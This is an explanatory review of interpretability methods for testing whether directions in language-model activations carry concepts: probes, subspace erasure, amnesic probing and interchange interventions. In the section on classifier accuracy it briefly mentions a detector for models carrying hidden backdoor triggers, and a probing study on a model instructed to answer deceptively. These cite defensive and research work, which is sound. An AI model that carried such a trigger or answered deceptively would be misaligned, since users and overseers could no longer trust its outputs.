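# Subspace projection and linear relational maps as tests of concept directions in language models

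## What it means to call a direction in a language model meaningful

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, look for patterns in those numbers that match concepts people recognise. The pattern they propose is often a direction, a particular way of shifting the numbers that should move the output towards a concept such as France.

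Showing that a direction plays a part in a model's computation is harder than proposing the direction, and two kinds of test have become common. In one, researchers delete or swap the part of the internal state along the direction and check what happens to the output. In the other, they fit a simple map from the internal state for a name, such as Paris, to the answer to one question about it, then test the map on names not used in the fitting.

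### From text to activations and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Berlin" may become "Ber" and "lin"). It converts each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Each vector has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL and more than 4,000 in the smallest Llama 2 model. The model then revises every token's vector in a series of steps called layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

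A layer has two parts. Attention draws in information from other positions in the text, and it is the only part that does so. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to the existing vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, the activation at layer ℓ is

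h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP block. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, the sum makes a model easier to take apart, because an activation equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

In the decoding step after the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. Each row produces a score for its token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The score for "France" therefore depends on how far the final activation extends in the direction of the "France" row.

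### Where facts about a subject gather

Many of the tests use simple facts because their answers can be checked. Each fact has a subject (Paris), a relation (is located in) and an object (France). In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) treat the concept "located in France" as the pairing of that relation with that object, and look for its direction in the model's activations for subjects such as Paris.

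They read the activation at the subject's last token, the "lin" of "Berlin". Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so this is the first position at which the whole name is available. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about the subject collects there in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They decoded the activation as though it were final, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words. The share came close to 50% in the later layers, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's starting vectors. Most of the difference came from the early MLP blocks, and Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment. However, the count includes associations as well as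 facts. The list for Sukarno, the Indonesian president, contains "Bangkok" as well as "Jakarta".

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested activations by whether the model still answered correctly. They copied the subject's activations from one layer into every layer above it and searched for the earliest layer at which the answer stayed right. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though some facts took until layer 15 or 20. The activation from that layer alone was often not enough. When they put another subject's activations into the layers below, LLaMA kept the right answer in 55.5% of cases and Qwen in 44%. A test that reads or edits only one layer may therefore miss part of the retrieval process.

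Models also differ in which components contribute most to factual recall. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLP blocks to recall at the last subject token.

### Directions, subspaces and projections

A direction in activation space is a vector, usually scaled to length one. The dot product of an activation h and a direction u of length one measures how far h points along u. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of h and u and adding the results. Multiplying u by the dot product gives the projection of h onto u, which is the part of h that lies along u.

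The toy activation h = (2, 1, 5) and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a dot product of 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, so the projection of h onto u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting this from h leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). The remainder's dot product with u is zero, which means it has no component along u.

A concept may need more than one direction. All linear combinations of a set of directions form a subspace, and a single direction spans a one-dimensional subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then P = UUᵀ is the orthogonal projection onto it. Ph is the part of the activation h inside the subspace, and h − Ph is the part outside. In the toy example, adding (0, 0, 1) as a second direction makes the inside part (1.2, 1.6, 5) and the outside part (0.8, −0.6, 0).

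### Why anyone expects a concept to have a direction

The usual ground is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives it as a sum:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Here b is constant, each v is the direction of an interpretable concept and is nearly orthogonal to the others, and each α is the strength of that concept in the input. Projecting h onto v₁ then gives roughly α₁.

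Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defender can always reply that a concept that failed was not one of the features that are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues would prefer researchers to state the hypothesis for one model, one location inside it, one concept and one set of inputs. How the concept is defined matters. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached 62 to 75% accuracy for black and white stones, but 99% for "my stone" and "your stone".

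*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that because decoding and part of attention are linear, whatever these parts read out must lie in a subspace that stays fixed across contexts. For example, "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" would share a France direction. This seems right for information that a linear component does read out, but it doesn't show that a researcher has found the direction the component uses.

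Researchers find candidate directions in several ways. They can train a linear classifier (a probe) to separate activations for French cities from those for other cities, and use its weights as the candidate direction. They can subtract the average activation for the other cities from the average for the French ones. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each direction stands for.

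### Four claims in one word

To call such a candidate "meaningful" can be to make any of four claims:

- Reading: the activation's position along the direction reveals whether the concept applies.
- Use: the model's later computation depends on that position, so changing it changes the output.
- Specificity: the direction carries this concept and little else.
- Transfer: the direction also works on inputs that had no part in finding it.

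Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on a language model's activations for city names, and it almost perfectly separates French cities such as Bordeaux, Toulouse and Grenoble from cities elsewhere, such as Hamburg, Osaka and Nairobi. The classifier's direction could equally track being located in France or having French-looking spelling, since the two go together in these lists.

Reading would then hold, at least for these lists, but use could fail. If the spelling direction were deleted, the model might still answer "France" for Bordeaux, because the answer depends on a fact represented along another direction. Specificity would fail because the direction would respond to French-looking words unrelated to location. On new cities, the classifier would wrongly accept Baton Rouge and might well miss Strasbourg.

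Even a direction that the model uses may not be specific to one concept. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) lists the next-token ranks for a prompt that asks for the country of the Eiffel Tower. France ranks first, but Paris ranks third and Europe thirteenth, though neither is a country. A direction fitted to French landmarks could easily pick up all three. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises the general concern that, even when a concept has a direction, an estimate from limited data may mix in whatever else tends to occur with that concept.

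### Why a classifier's accuracy cannot settle use

A classifier's accuracy is evidence that a concept can be read from an activation. The classifier is not part of the model, and its training does not depend on what the later layers do with the activation. The information it detects may be left over from earlier processing and unused by those layers.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the point exact with a toy language. The verb "walk" is always plural and occurs 30% of the time, while "go" is always singular and occurs 70% of the time. Activations have two coordinates, one for grammatical number and one for the choice of verb. Knowing the verb is enough to know the number, so the verb coordinate carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, and a classifier could read number from it without error. Yet the number coordinate, not the verb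 coordinate, determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

The usual safeguards do not rule out this problem. Testing on new cities helps little if their names have the same spelling pattern. A control task retrains the classifier on random labels and subtracts the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. This detects classifiers flexible enough to fit anything, but a classifier that relied on French spelling would still pass because the spelling is a real regularity.

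Experiments support this. Chanin and colleagues compared directions from a linear classifier with directions made by averaging the activations of subjects that share an object. They tested both on a range of relations, then edited the subject's activations by subtracting the old object's direction and adding the new one's. An edit succeeded if the new object became more probable than the old one.

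| Model | Method | Classification accuracy | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | Linear classifier | 73% | 69% |
| Llama2-7b | Averaging | 70% | 55% |
| GPT-J | Linear classifier | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-J | Averaging | 73% | 56% |

The methods Chanin and colleagues compared produced directions that were about equally good for reading, with accuracies only two or three points apart. When the directions were used for edits, however, their success at changing the model's answer differed by 14 to 20 points.

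In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single classifier that separated true from false statements using the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features in two ways, by alignment with the classifier and by how strongly the model's True-or-False answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Deleting features on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the classifier and 1% for random features. The gap remained but narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose features on half the data and tested them on the other half.

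If a classifier can recover the right answer from a model's activation when the model answers wrongly, the information was present, but it is less clear where the model failed to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials with a wrong answer, a classifier recovered the right one from the final-layer activation 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows that such information can reach the output scores without affecting the final choice. It gives the example of a model that always outputs the same option while the score of another option encodes the correct answer exactly. A classifier on this model's activation would be right on every error, but so would a classifier on its output scores.

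Classifiers can rely on superficial features, but that doesn't mean they usually do. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) traced the decisions of classifiers for relation types back to individual tokens and found that only a small fraction of the errors fitted a reliance on wording. Some tasks, such as monitoring, only require reading information from the model, so a direction can be useful for them whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, built from a difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous. Its score for ranking triggered inputs above normal ones exceeded 99%, where 50% is chance.

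Researchers have to intervene on a model to show that it uses a direction. Removal tests delete the projection onto a subspace, replacement tests swap in the projection from another input, and both look for a change in the model's output. Linear relational maps primarily test transfer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) fit a map on a few subjects and check whether it reproduces the model's own answers for others. Inverting the map also produces edits that test use. Neither family of tests establishes specificity by itself, so researchers also have to record what else changed or stayed the same besides the answer.

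## Removing a subspace and watching what the model loses

In a removal test, researchers remove the part of the activation h that lies in the chosen subspace, and the model continues its computation with the rest, h − Ph. This is also written (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a model answers "France" for Bordeaux but stops doing so when researchers delete the candidate direction for "located in France". The model may have been using that direction, or the deletion may have removed something else it needed. The main difficulty with removal tests is telling these two cases apart.

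### Zero or the average

The formula (I − P)h sets the activation's position along the direction to zero, which is neutral only if activations centre on zero. Suppose French cities have an average dot product of 12 with the direction, and an equal number of other cities average 8. Setting the value to zero moves a typical French city's activation by 12, three times the gap between the two groups, while setting it to the overall average of 10 moves it by 2.

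Setting the value along the direction to zero or to its average makes it the same for every city, which deletes the distinction between French and other cities. Setting it to zero also shifts all the activations by 10, a change unrelated to France. The later layers are nonlinear and may work poorly on activations outside their natural range. To use the average, researchers compute h − P(h − μ), where μ is the average activation.

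### Choosing what to remove

The obvious direction to remove is the weight vector of a trained classifier. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Null It Out* that removing it is usually not enough, because a new classifier can often recover the concept from what remains. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes its weight vector, trains another on the edited vectors, and continues until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. On word vectors for male- and female-associated words, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

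A two-dimensional example shows how a concept can survive a single removal. Five French cities lie at (2, 3), (2, 4), (2, 5), (2, 6) and (2, 7), and five other cities lie at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) and (0, 4). A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two groups, draws its boundary halfway between them, so its weight vector points along the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves the French cities at 3 to 7 and the others at 0 to 4. A new classifier with its cutoff between 3 and 4 still classifies eight of the ten cities correctly.

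Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that the support vector machine's boundary depends only on the points at the edges of the groups, not on where most of each group lies. They therefore remove the difference between the two group averages instead, which is (2, 3) in the example. Each French city then lands exactly on a city from the other group, so no classifier can separate the two groups. In their gender experiments, one such projection was enough, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

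Another approach trains the projection and the classifier against each other. The classifier is trained to predict the concept, while the projection, limited to a fixed number of dimensions, is trained to make that prediction as poor as possible. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues call their version RLACE in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022). They tried it on short biographies, aiming to remove the person's gender but keep the profession. The activations came from BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words.

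| Removed from BERT's activations | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| One classifier direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100 dimensions, chosen by INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| One dimension, chosen by RLACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Removing a single direction was therefore enough to hide gender from a linear classifier, but removing an ordinary classifier's weight vector did not hide it.

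Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) replaces the search with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" direction has a short proof. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation, so if those activations are equal, every class gets the same average score. With the convex losses normally used to train classifiers, variation around that average score cannot lower the expected loss.

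Many edits make the averages coincide, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a concept with two values, write δ for the difference between the class averages and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The formula then comes to

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The edit moves each activation along the line joining the class averages so that both averages equal μ. If the activations have a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction, the formula reduces to (I − P)h, where P is the projection onto δ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, in this case, erasing a concept with a steering vector (a direction for pushing outputs towards or away from a concept) is the same operation as LEACE.

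Some of the concept can remain even when the guarantee holds. Suppose that after an erasure nine French cities lie at −1 and one at 9, while nine other cities lie at 1 and one at −9. Both groups average zero, so a classifier trained in the usual way can't tell them apart, but a cutoff at zero sorts 18 of the 20 correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can still rank one class above the other when their averages are equal. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues noted that, with their own method, gender may be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses.

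### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned removal into a systematic test of whether a model uses a property. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

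| Property | Classifier accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
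| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The result for coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) is fairly convincing. Removing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the activations, but removing them did not lower word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, classifier accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal. The result for grammatical role is weak evidence, because INLP had deleted nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy almost as much.

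Elazar and colleagues also checked which words BERT became worse at predicting. With the word hidden from BERT, removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, while random removal left it at 83.5%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". We would expect these results if the deletion removed part-of-speech information, because knowing a word's part of speech narrows the candidates far more for determiners than for nouns, of which there are thousands. This pattern is better evidence than the overall fall in accuracy, which general damage to the model could also cause.

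### Verbal number and correct answers

Guerner and colleagues, who used a toy language of "walk" and "go" to show how a correlated feature can reveal a concept, also ran removal tests on real models. They used LEACE to find one direction for verbal number ("walks" or "walk") in GPT-2 large and Llama 2, and one for grammatical gender in a small French GPT-2. They measured information using the models' own next-word probabilities rather than a separate classifier. To break correlations, they combined the part of an activation inside the subspace with the parts outside it from other texts' activations.

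Each of their four measures is a share of the information in the full activation. The ideal value is 1, though estimation error can push a measure slightly above that.

| Measure | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: concept information missing from the outside part | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation: concept information present in the inside part | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
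| Containment: other information missing from the inside part | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability: other information present in the outside part | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

For verbal number, removing the direction eliminated about three quarters of the concept information and left the rest of the prediction almost intact. But the direction alone carried only about half of the information. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether LEACE had picked up correlated features or the models encode number partly nonlinearly. Setting the direction to its value from a singular or plural context still made the models choose the matching verb form almost as reliably as they normally chose the right one.

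For French gender, removing the subspace barely reduced the model's accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model ignores gender, because much of the gender information remained after the removal. Guerner and colleagues attribute the result to the French model, which is smaller and had less training data.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. Adding this direction to Qwen2-7B's activations during generation lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions shifted the rate by 0.8 points, and directions orthogonal to the learned one shifted it by 0.3. The learned direction therefore has a modest effect on the answers.

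Cho and colleagues also erased the direction with RLACE in five models. A classifier's score for telling correct from incorrect answers fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that the subspace is necessary for detecting correctness. But the test did not measure whether the models' own answers got worse, so it shows that the erasure worked but leaves open whether the models needed what it removed.

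Erasure also doesn't show how many dimensions the models use, since removing one can be enough to make a linear classifier fail even if the mechanism occupies eight. To find the number, Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that swapping its contents between inputs changes the answer. DAS worked best with one to five dimensions.

### When performance falls

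Concluding that a model uses a concept because it performs worse without it assumes, among other things, that deleting something unrelated would have done less harm. The standard check is to delete random directions. *LEACE* reports a demanding version of this test, which erased part of speech from the input to every layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the average prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

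Removing random directions can be too weak a control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so removing random ones may take out far less variation than removing those found with a classifier. A fairer control would match the size of the change to the activations as well as the number of dimensions removed.

The inference also assumes that the deleted subspace holds the concept rather than something correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, describe a model that identifies people's professions without using gender. Its activations have one coordinate for profession and one for gender. Even if the gender coordinate separates the genders perfectly, a classifier trained to detect gender will also give the profession coordinate some weight whenever this widens the gap between borderline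 cases.

Suppose the resulting direction is (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate represents profession and the second represents gender. A person represented by (1, 3) has a dot product of 3 with this direction, so removing it leaves (1, 3) − (1.8, 2.4) = (−0.8, 0.6). The profession coordinate has changed sign, so the model now gives the wrong profession, and its accuracy falls even though it never used gender.

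LEACE can also alter properties correlated with the one it is meant to remove. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, the class averages for gender also differ in profession, so making those averages equal alters both. Fitting the removal on data that balances the two properties reduces the problem, but only if the researcher knows which correlated property to balance.

Elazar and colleagues used a different control. After the removal, they gave BERT the correct label for the deleted property and retrained the part that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for coarse part of speech, above the original 94.1%, but reached only 73.8% for grammatical role, so removing grammatical role must have destroyed other information too. Recovery is weaker evidence than failure to recover, because retraining may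 teach the model to use the label in a way it did not before.

Finally, the deletion has to be small enough that its effect can be attributed to the concept. INLP is the method most prone to deleting too much. Kumar and colleagues prove that its repeated projections can eventually remove everything in an activation. In word vectors, INLP's many projections had seemed to improve agreement with human judgements of word similarity, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their single targeted one, so the effect was unrelated to gender.

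The choice of method can also change the layers at which a property seems to matter. *LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech test on BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17, had little effect before layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11. An older method called SAL also equalises the class averages, but it doesn't correct for correlations or preserve the overall average. In the all-layer test on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, SAL raised the error to 3.24 bits per byte, which is worse than predicting words from their frequency alone. The increase was about two and a half times LEACE's, so a researcher using only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

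### When nothing changes

A null result can support the conclusion that the model does not use the concept, but only if the removal was complete. In the biographies, deleting one classifier direction left gender readable 99% of the time. Training new classifiers on the edited activations will expose this kind of failure. At least one should be nonlinear, since the model's later layers are nonlinear. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance on the word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose, so some doubt about whether the removal was complete will usually remain.

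A null result at one layer supports a claim about that layer only, because even after a complete removal, the model may hold the same information at another token position or have used it in an earlier layer. Phrase boundaries looked irrelevant at BERT's last layer, but word prediction got slightly worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and removed the boundaries from the middle layers. Hochman and colleagues found that factual retrieval spreads over many layers, with much redundancy, which suggests that removing a fact at one layer could also miss copies elsewhere.

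Later layers can also restore removed information, an effect often called self-repair. Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from single layers of BERT and trained classifiers on the layers above. When the word was visible and the deletion was in one of the first seven layers, the classifiers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than they did without the deletion. Deletions in higher layers lowered scores by 17 to 46 points.

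When the word was hidden, by contrast, deleting part of speech from layer 2 left classifiers on the later layers with 33 to 42% accuracy, little better than the 32% they would get by always guessing the most common label. A likely explanation is that BERT can work out the part of speech again from the word itself when the word is visible, which need not involve a dedicated repair mechanism.

The all-layer version of LEACE handles both copies and repair, at least for linearly readable information. It erases the concept at the first layer, runs the next layer on the edited activations, and fits a new erasure to that layer's output, removing whatever the layer rebuilt. It repeats this up to the last layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because applying it at several layers reduces the model's output to gibberish.

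### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Many of these controls test whether an edit removed all of the concept and whether it left everything else alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call the first property completeness and the second selectivity. They measure both with classifiers that are trained on separate data and not used in the edit.

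After a perfect removal, such a classifier should give every value of the concept equal probability. For a concept with k values, completeness is

1 − [k / (k − 1)] · d,

where d is the total variation distance between the classifier's output and equal probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the classifier still gives "plural" 80% and "singular" 20%, then d is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. Selectivity compares the classifier's output for some other property before and after the edit, and equals 1 if nothing changed. The harmonic mean of the two gives an overall reliability score, so an edit that does nothing cannot score well by being perfectly selective.

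One study tested several methods of editing BERT's representations, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and not "keys". The classifiers learned from data in which each noun could be singular or plural independently of the other, so they could not confuse the two. Every method had a tradeoff between completeness (fully changing the target concept) and selectivity (leaving other concepts alone), and none was reliable at all layers. The more reliable edits also changed BERT's choice of verb more, which suggests that some weak results in earlier work came from poor edits rather than from concepts the model doesn't use.

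Canby and colleagues compared two removal methods, INLP and RLACE, with edits that push the activation towards the opposite value, such as from singular to plural. The removal methods were far less reliable. Their comparison covers one older model and one grammatical task, and it leaves out LEACE. Still, they argue that the most serious criticisms of interventions on concepts apply mainly to removal, and that researchers would do better to change a concept's value than to delete it.

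## Replacing the part of an activation that lies in a subspace

In a replacement test, the concept's new value comes from the model's own processing of another input. Researchers run the model on a source input and a target input and record one activation from each, at the same layer. They then swap the target's projection onto the subspace for the source's:

h_t′ = h_t + P(h_s − h_t)

The model continues its computation from h_t′. The formula equals (I − P)h_t + Ph_s, so the part of the target's activation outside the subspace does not change.

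Suppose the target is Hamburg, with h_t = (2, 1, 5), and the source is Bordeaux, with h_s = (7, 1, 3). The candidate direction for "located in France" is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Hamburg's dot product with u is 2 and Bordeaux's is 5. The difference h_s − h_t is (5, 0, −2), and its projection onto u is 3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0). Adding this to h_t gives (3.8, 3.4, 5). The dot product with u is now 5, the same as Bordeaux's, and the third coordinate is still Hamburg's.

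If the model uses this direction for location, it should now give France as Hamburg's country. This is a stricter test than removal, because damage to the activation could easily stop the model from answering "Germany" but is unlikely to produce "France" for one German city after another. Researchers also don't have to choose between setting the value along u to zero and setting it to the average. The new value is one that the model produces normally, but its combination with the rest of Hamburg's activation may never occur on ordinary text.

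### Adding a vector, and keeping only the subspace

Steering adds a fixed vector to every activation, as Cho and colleagues did with their direction for correct answers. Adding 3u to Hamburg's activation has the same effect as the swap. But a German city that starts with a dot product of 4 would end at 7, whereas a replacement would set it to 5, the value for Bordeaux. Successful steering shows that moving an activation along the direction changes the output, while a successful replacement shows that a value from a real input is enough to change the answer.

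Researchers can also reverse the removal test by keeping only Ph and deleting everything else, which for Hamburg leaves (1.2, 1.6, 0). This tests whether the subspace is sufficient for the answer. A successful replacement is weaker evidence of sufficiency, because the rest of the target's activation is still present and can contribute to the answer. If the rest encodes that the question is about countries, swapping the subspace part could turn "Germany" into "France" even though keeping only that part produces nonsense. Even when researchers keep only Ph, they usually leave other token positions unchanged, so attention can bring deleted information back in later layers.

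### How distributed alignment search finds a subspace

The subspace in a replacement test can come from a classifier or a difference of averages. DAS, which Cho and colleagues used to count dimensions, instead trains the subspace to make the replacements succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and applies it to a small network. The network receives two pairs of objects, each object a list of four numbers, and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. For circle, circle, star, moon the answer is "no", since only the first pair matches.

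1. The researchers state a hypothesis as a short algorithm with an intermediate variable. Here the algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the results. The variable to look for is "the first pair matches".
2. They combine inputs into pairs and use the algorithm to work out what a swap should do. Take circle, circle, star, moon as the target and sun, cloud, tree, tree as the source. The source's first pair doesn't match. With that value in place of the target's own, neither pair matches, so the predicted answer changes from "no" to "yes".
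3. They choose a layer and a number of dimensions k, and start with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix W, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the activations. They rotate both activations, swap the first k coordinates, and rotate back. This is the replacement formula with P = W_kᵀW_k, where W_k holds the first k rows of W.
4. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust W by gradient descent, so that the network gives the predicted answer with higher probability across many pairs.
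5. They test the finished subspace on pairs they held out from training. The share on which the network's top answer is the predicted one is the interchange accuracy.

On a yes-or-no task, guessing gives an interchange accuracy of 50%, so a score of 60% would be poor. Researchers also compare interchange accuracy with the network's ordinary accuracy, because a network that often fails the task without an intervention is unlikely to follow the algorithm after one.

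The rotation matters because networks often spread a variable over many coordinates. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, earlier work on the sameness task found no set of individual neurons that played the role of the hypothesised variables, but rotating the activations of a layer was enough to reveal them. (Geiger is one of the developers of DAS.)

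### Swapping relations in Llama-3-8B

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "Austria: Vienna" and "China: Beijing", a model will usually complete "Germany:" with "Berlin". *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a small subspace carries the relation the examples share.

The researchers used 34 relations from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, with 12 examples per prompt and 90 test questions per relation. In the comparison prompts, the examples did not share a consistent relation, for instance because the researchers had shuffled the answers. They recorded Llama-3-8B's activation at the last token of the prompt, at layer 30 of 32. To find the subspace, they computed the covariance between these activations and the output-matrix rows for the correct answers, then kept the strongest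 directions until these accounted for 98% of the squared covariance, which took 73 of the 4,096 dimensions.

Tang and colleagues then moved parts of the activation from the run with good examples into the comparison run. With good examples and no intervention, the model's accuracy was 66.0%.

| Part replaced | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
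| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

Replacing the 4,023 dimensions outside the subspace (its orthogonal complement) is a good control for the size of the intervention. It had no effect, while replacing the part in the subspace, which has under 2% of the activation's dimensions, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

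In a second experiment, the source prompt demonstrated a different relation from the target prompt, and a swap counted as a success if the model's answer followed the source's relation. Swapping the learned subspace succeeded in 58.8% of cases. The success rate was 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace estimated from an unrelated task, about the same as the 2.5% without any intervention.

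The pattern held in Qwen2.5-7B, where replacing 45 of 3,584 dimensions recovered 83.7% of the lost accuracy, and replacing the complement lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%. It was weaker when the model had to infer the language from English words shown with French or Spanish translations. Replacing a 92-dimensional subspace then recovered 40.5% of the lost accuracy, though swaps between the two languages still succeeded about two thirds of the time.

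These results show convincingly that the subspace affects the answer, but less clearly that it carries a relation. Suppose the source prompt asks for France's official language and the target prompt asks for its capital. Swapping the subspace could produce "French" by transferring the relation "official language", which the remaining layers would then apply to France, or by transferring the answer itself. The second explanation seems likelier, because only two layers remain after the swap and the subspace was built from the output rows of the answers. A source prompt about Japan's official language would separate the two, since the model should still answer "French" if the swap transfers the relation, but "Japanese" if it transfers the answer.

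Tang and colleagues also found that the parts of activations inside the subspace cluster by relation and hardly at all by the prompt's format, while the parts outside it do the reverse. This fits either explanation, because all the answers to a given relation are of one kind, such as languages or capitals.

The subspace holds most of what the swap can transfer, but the complement sometimes holds some too. In a further test, the researchers added the activation change produced by the examples to a run without any examples. The part of the change outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one example and 58% with twelve. The part inside gave 51% and about 66%, and the full model reached 55% and 75%.

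### Moving concepts between contexts

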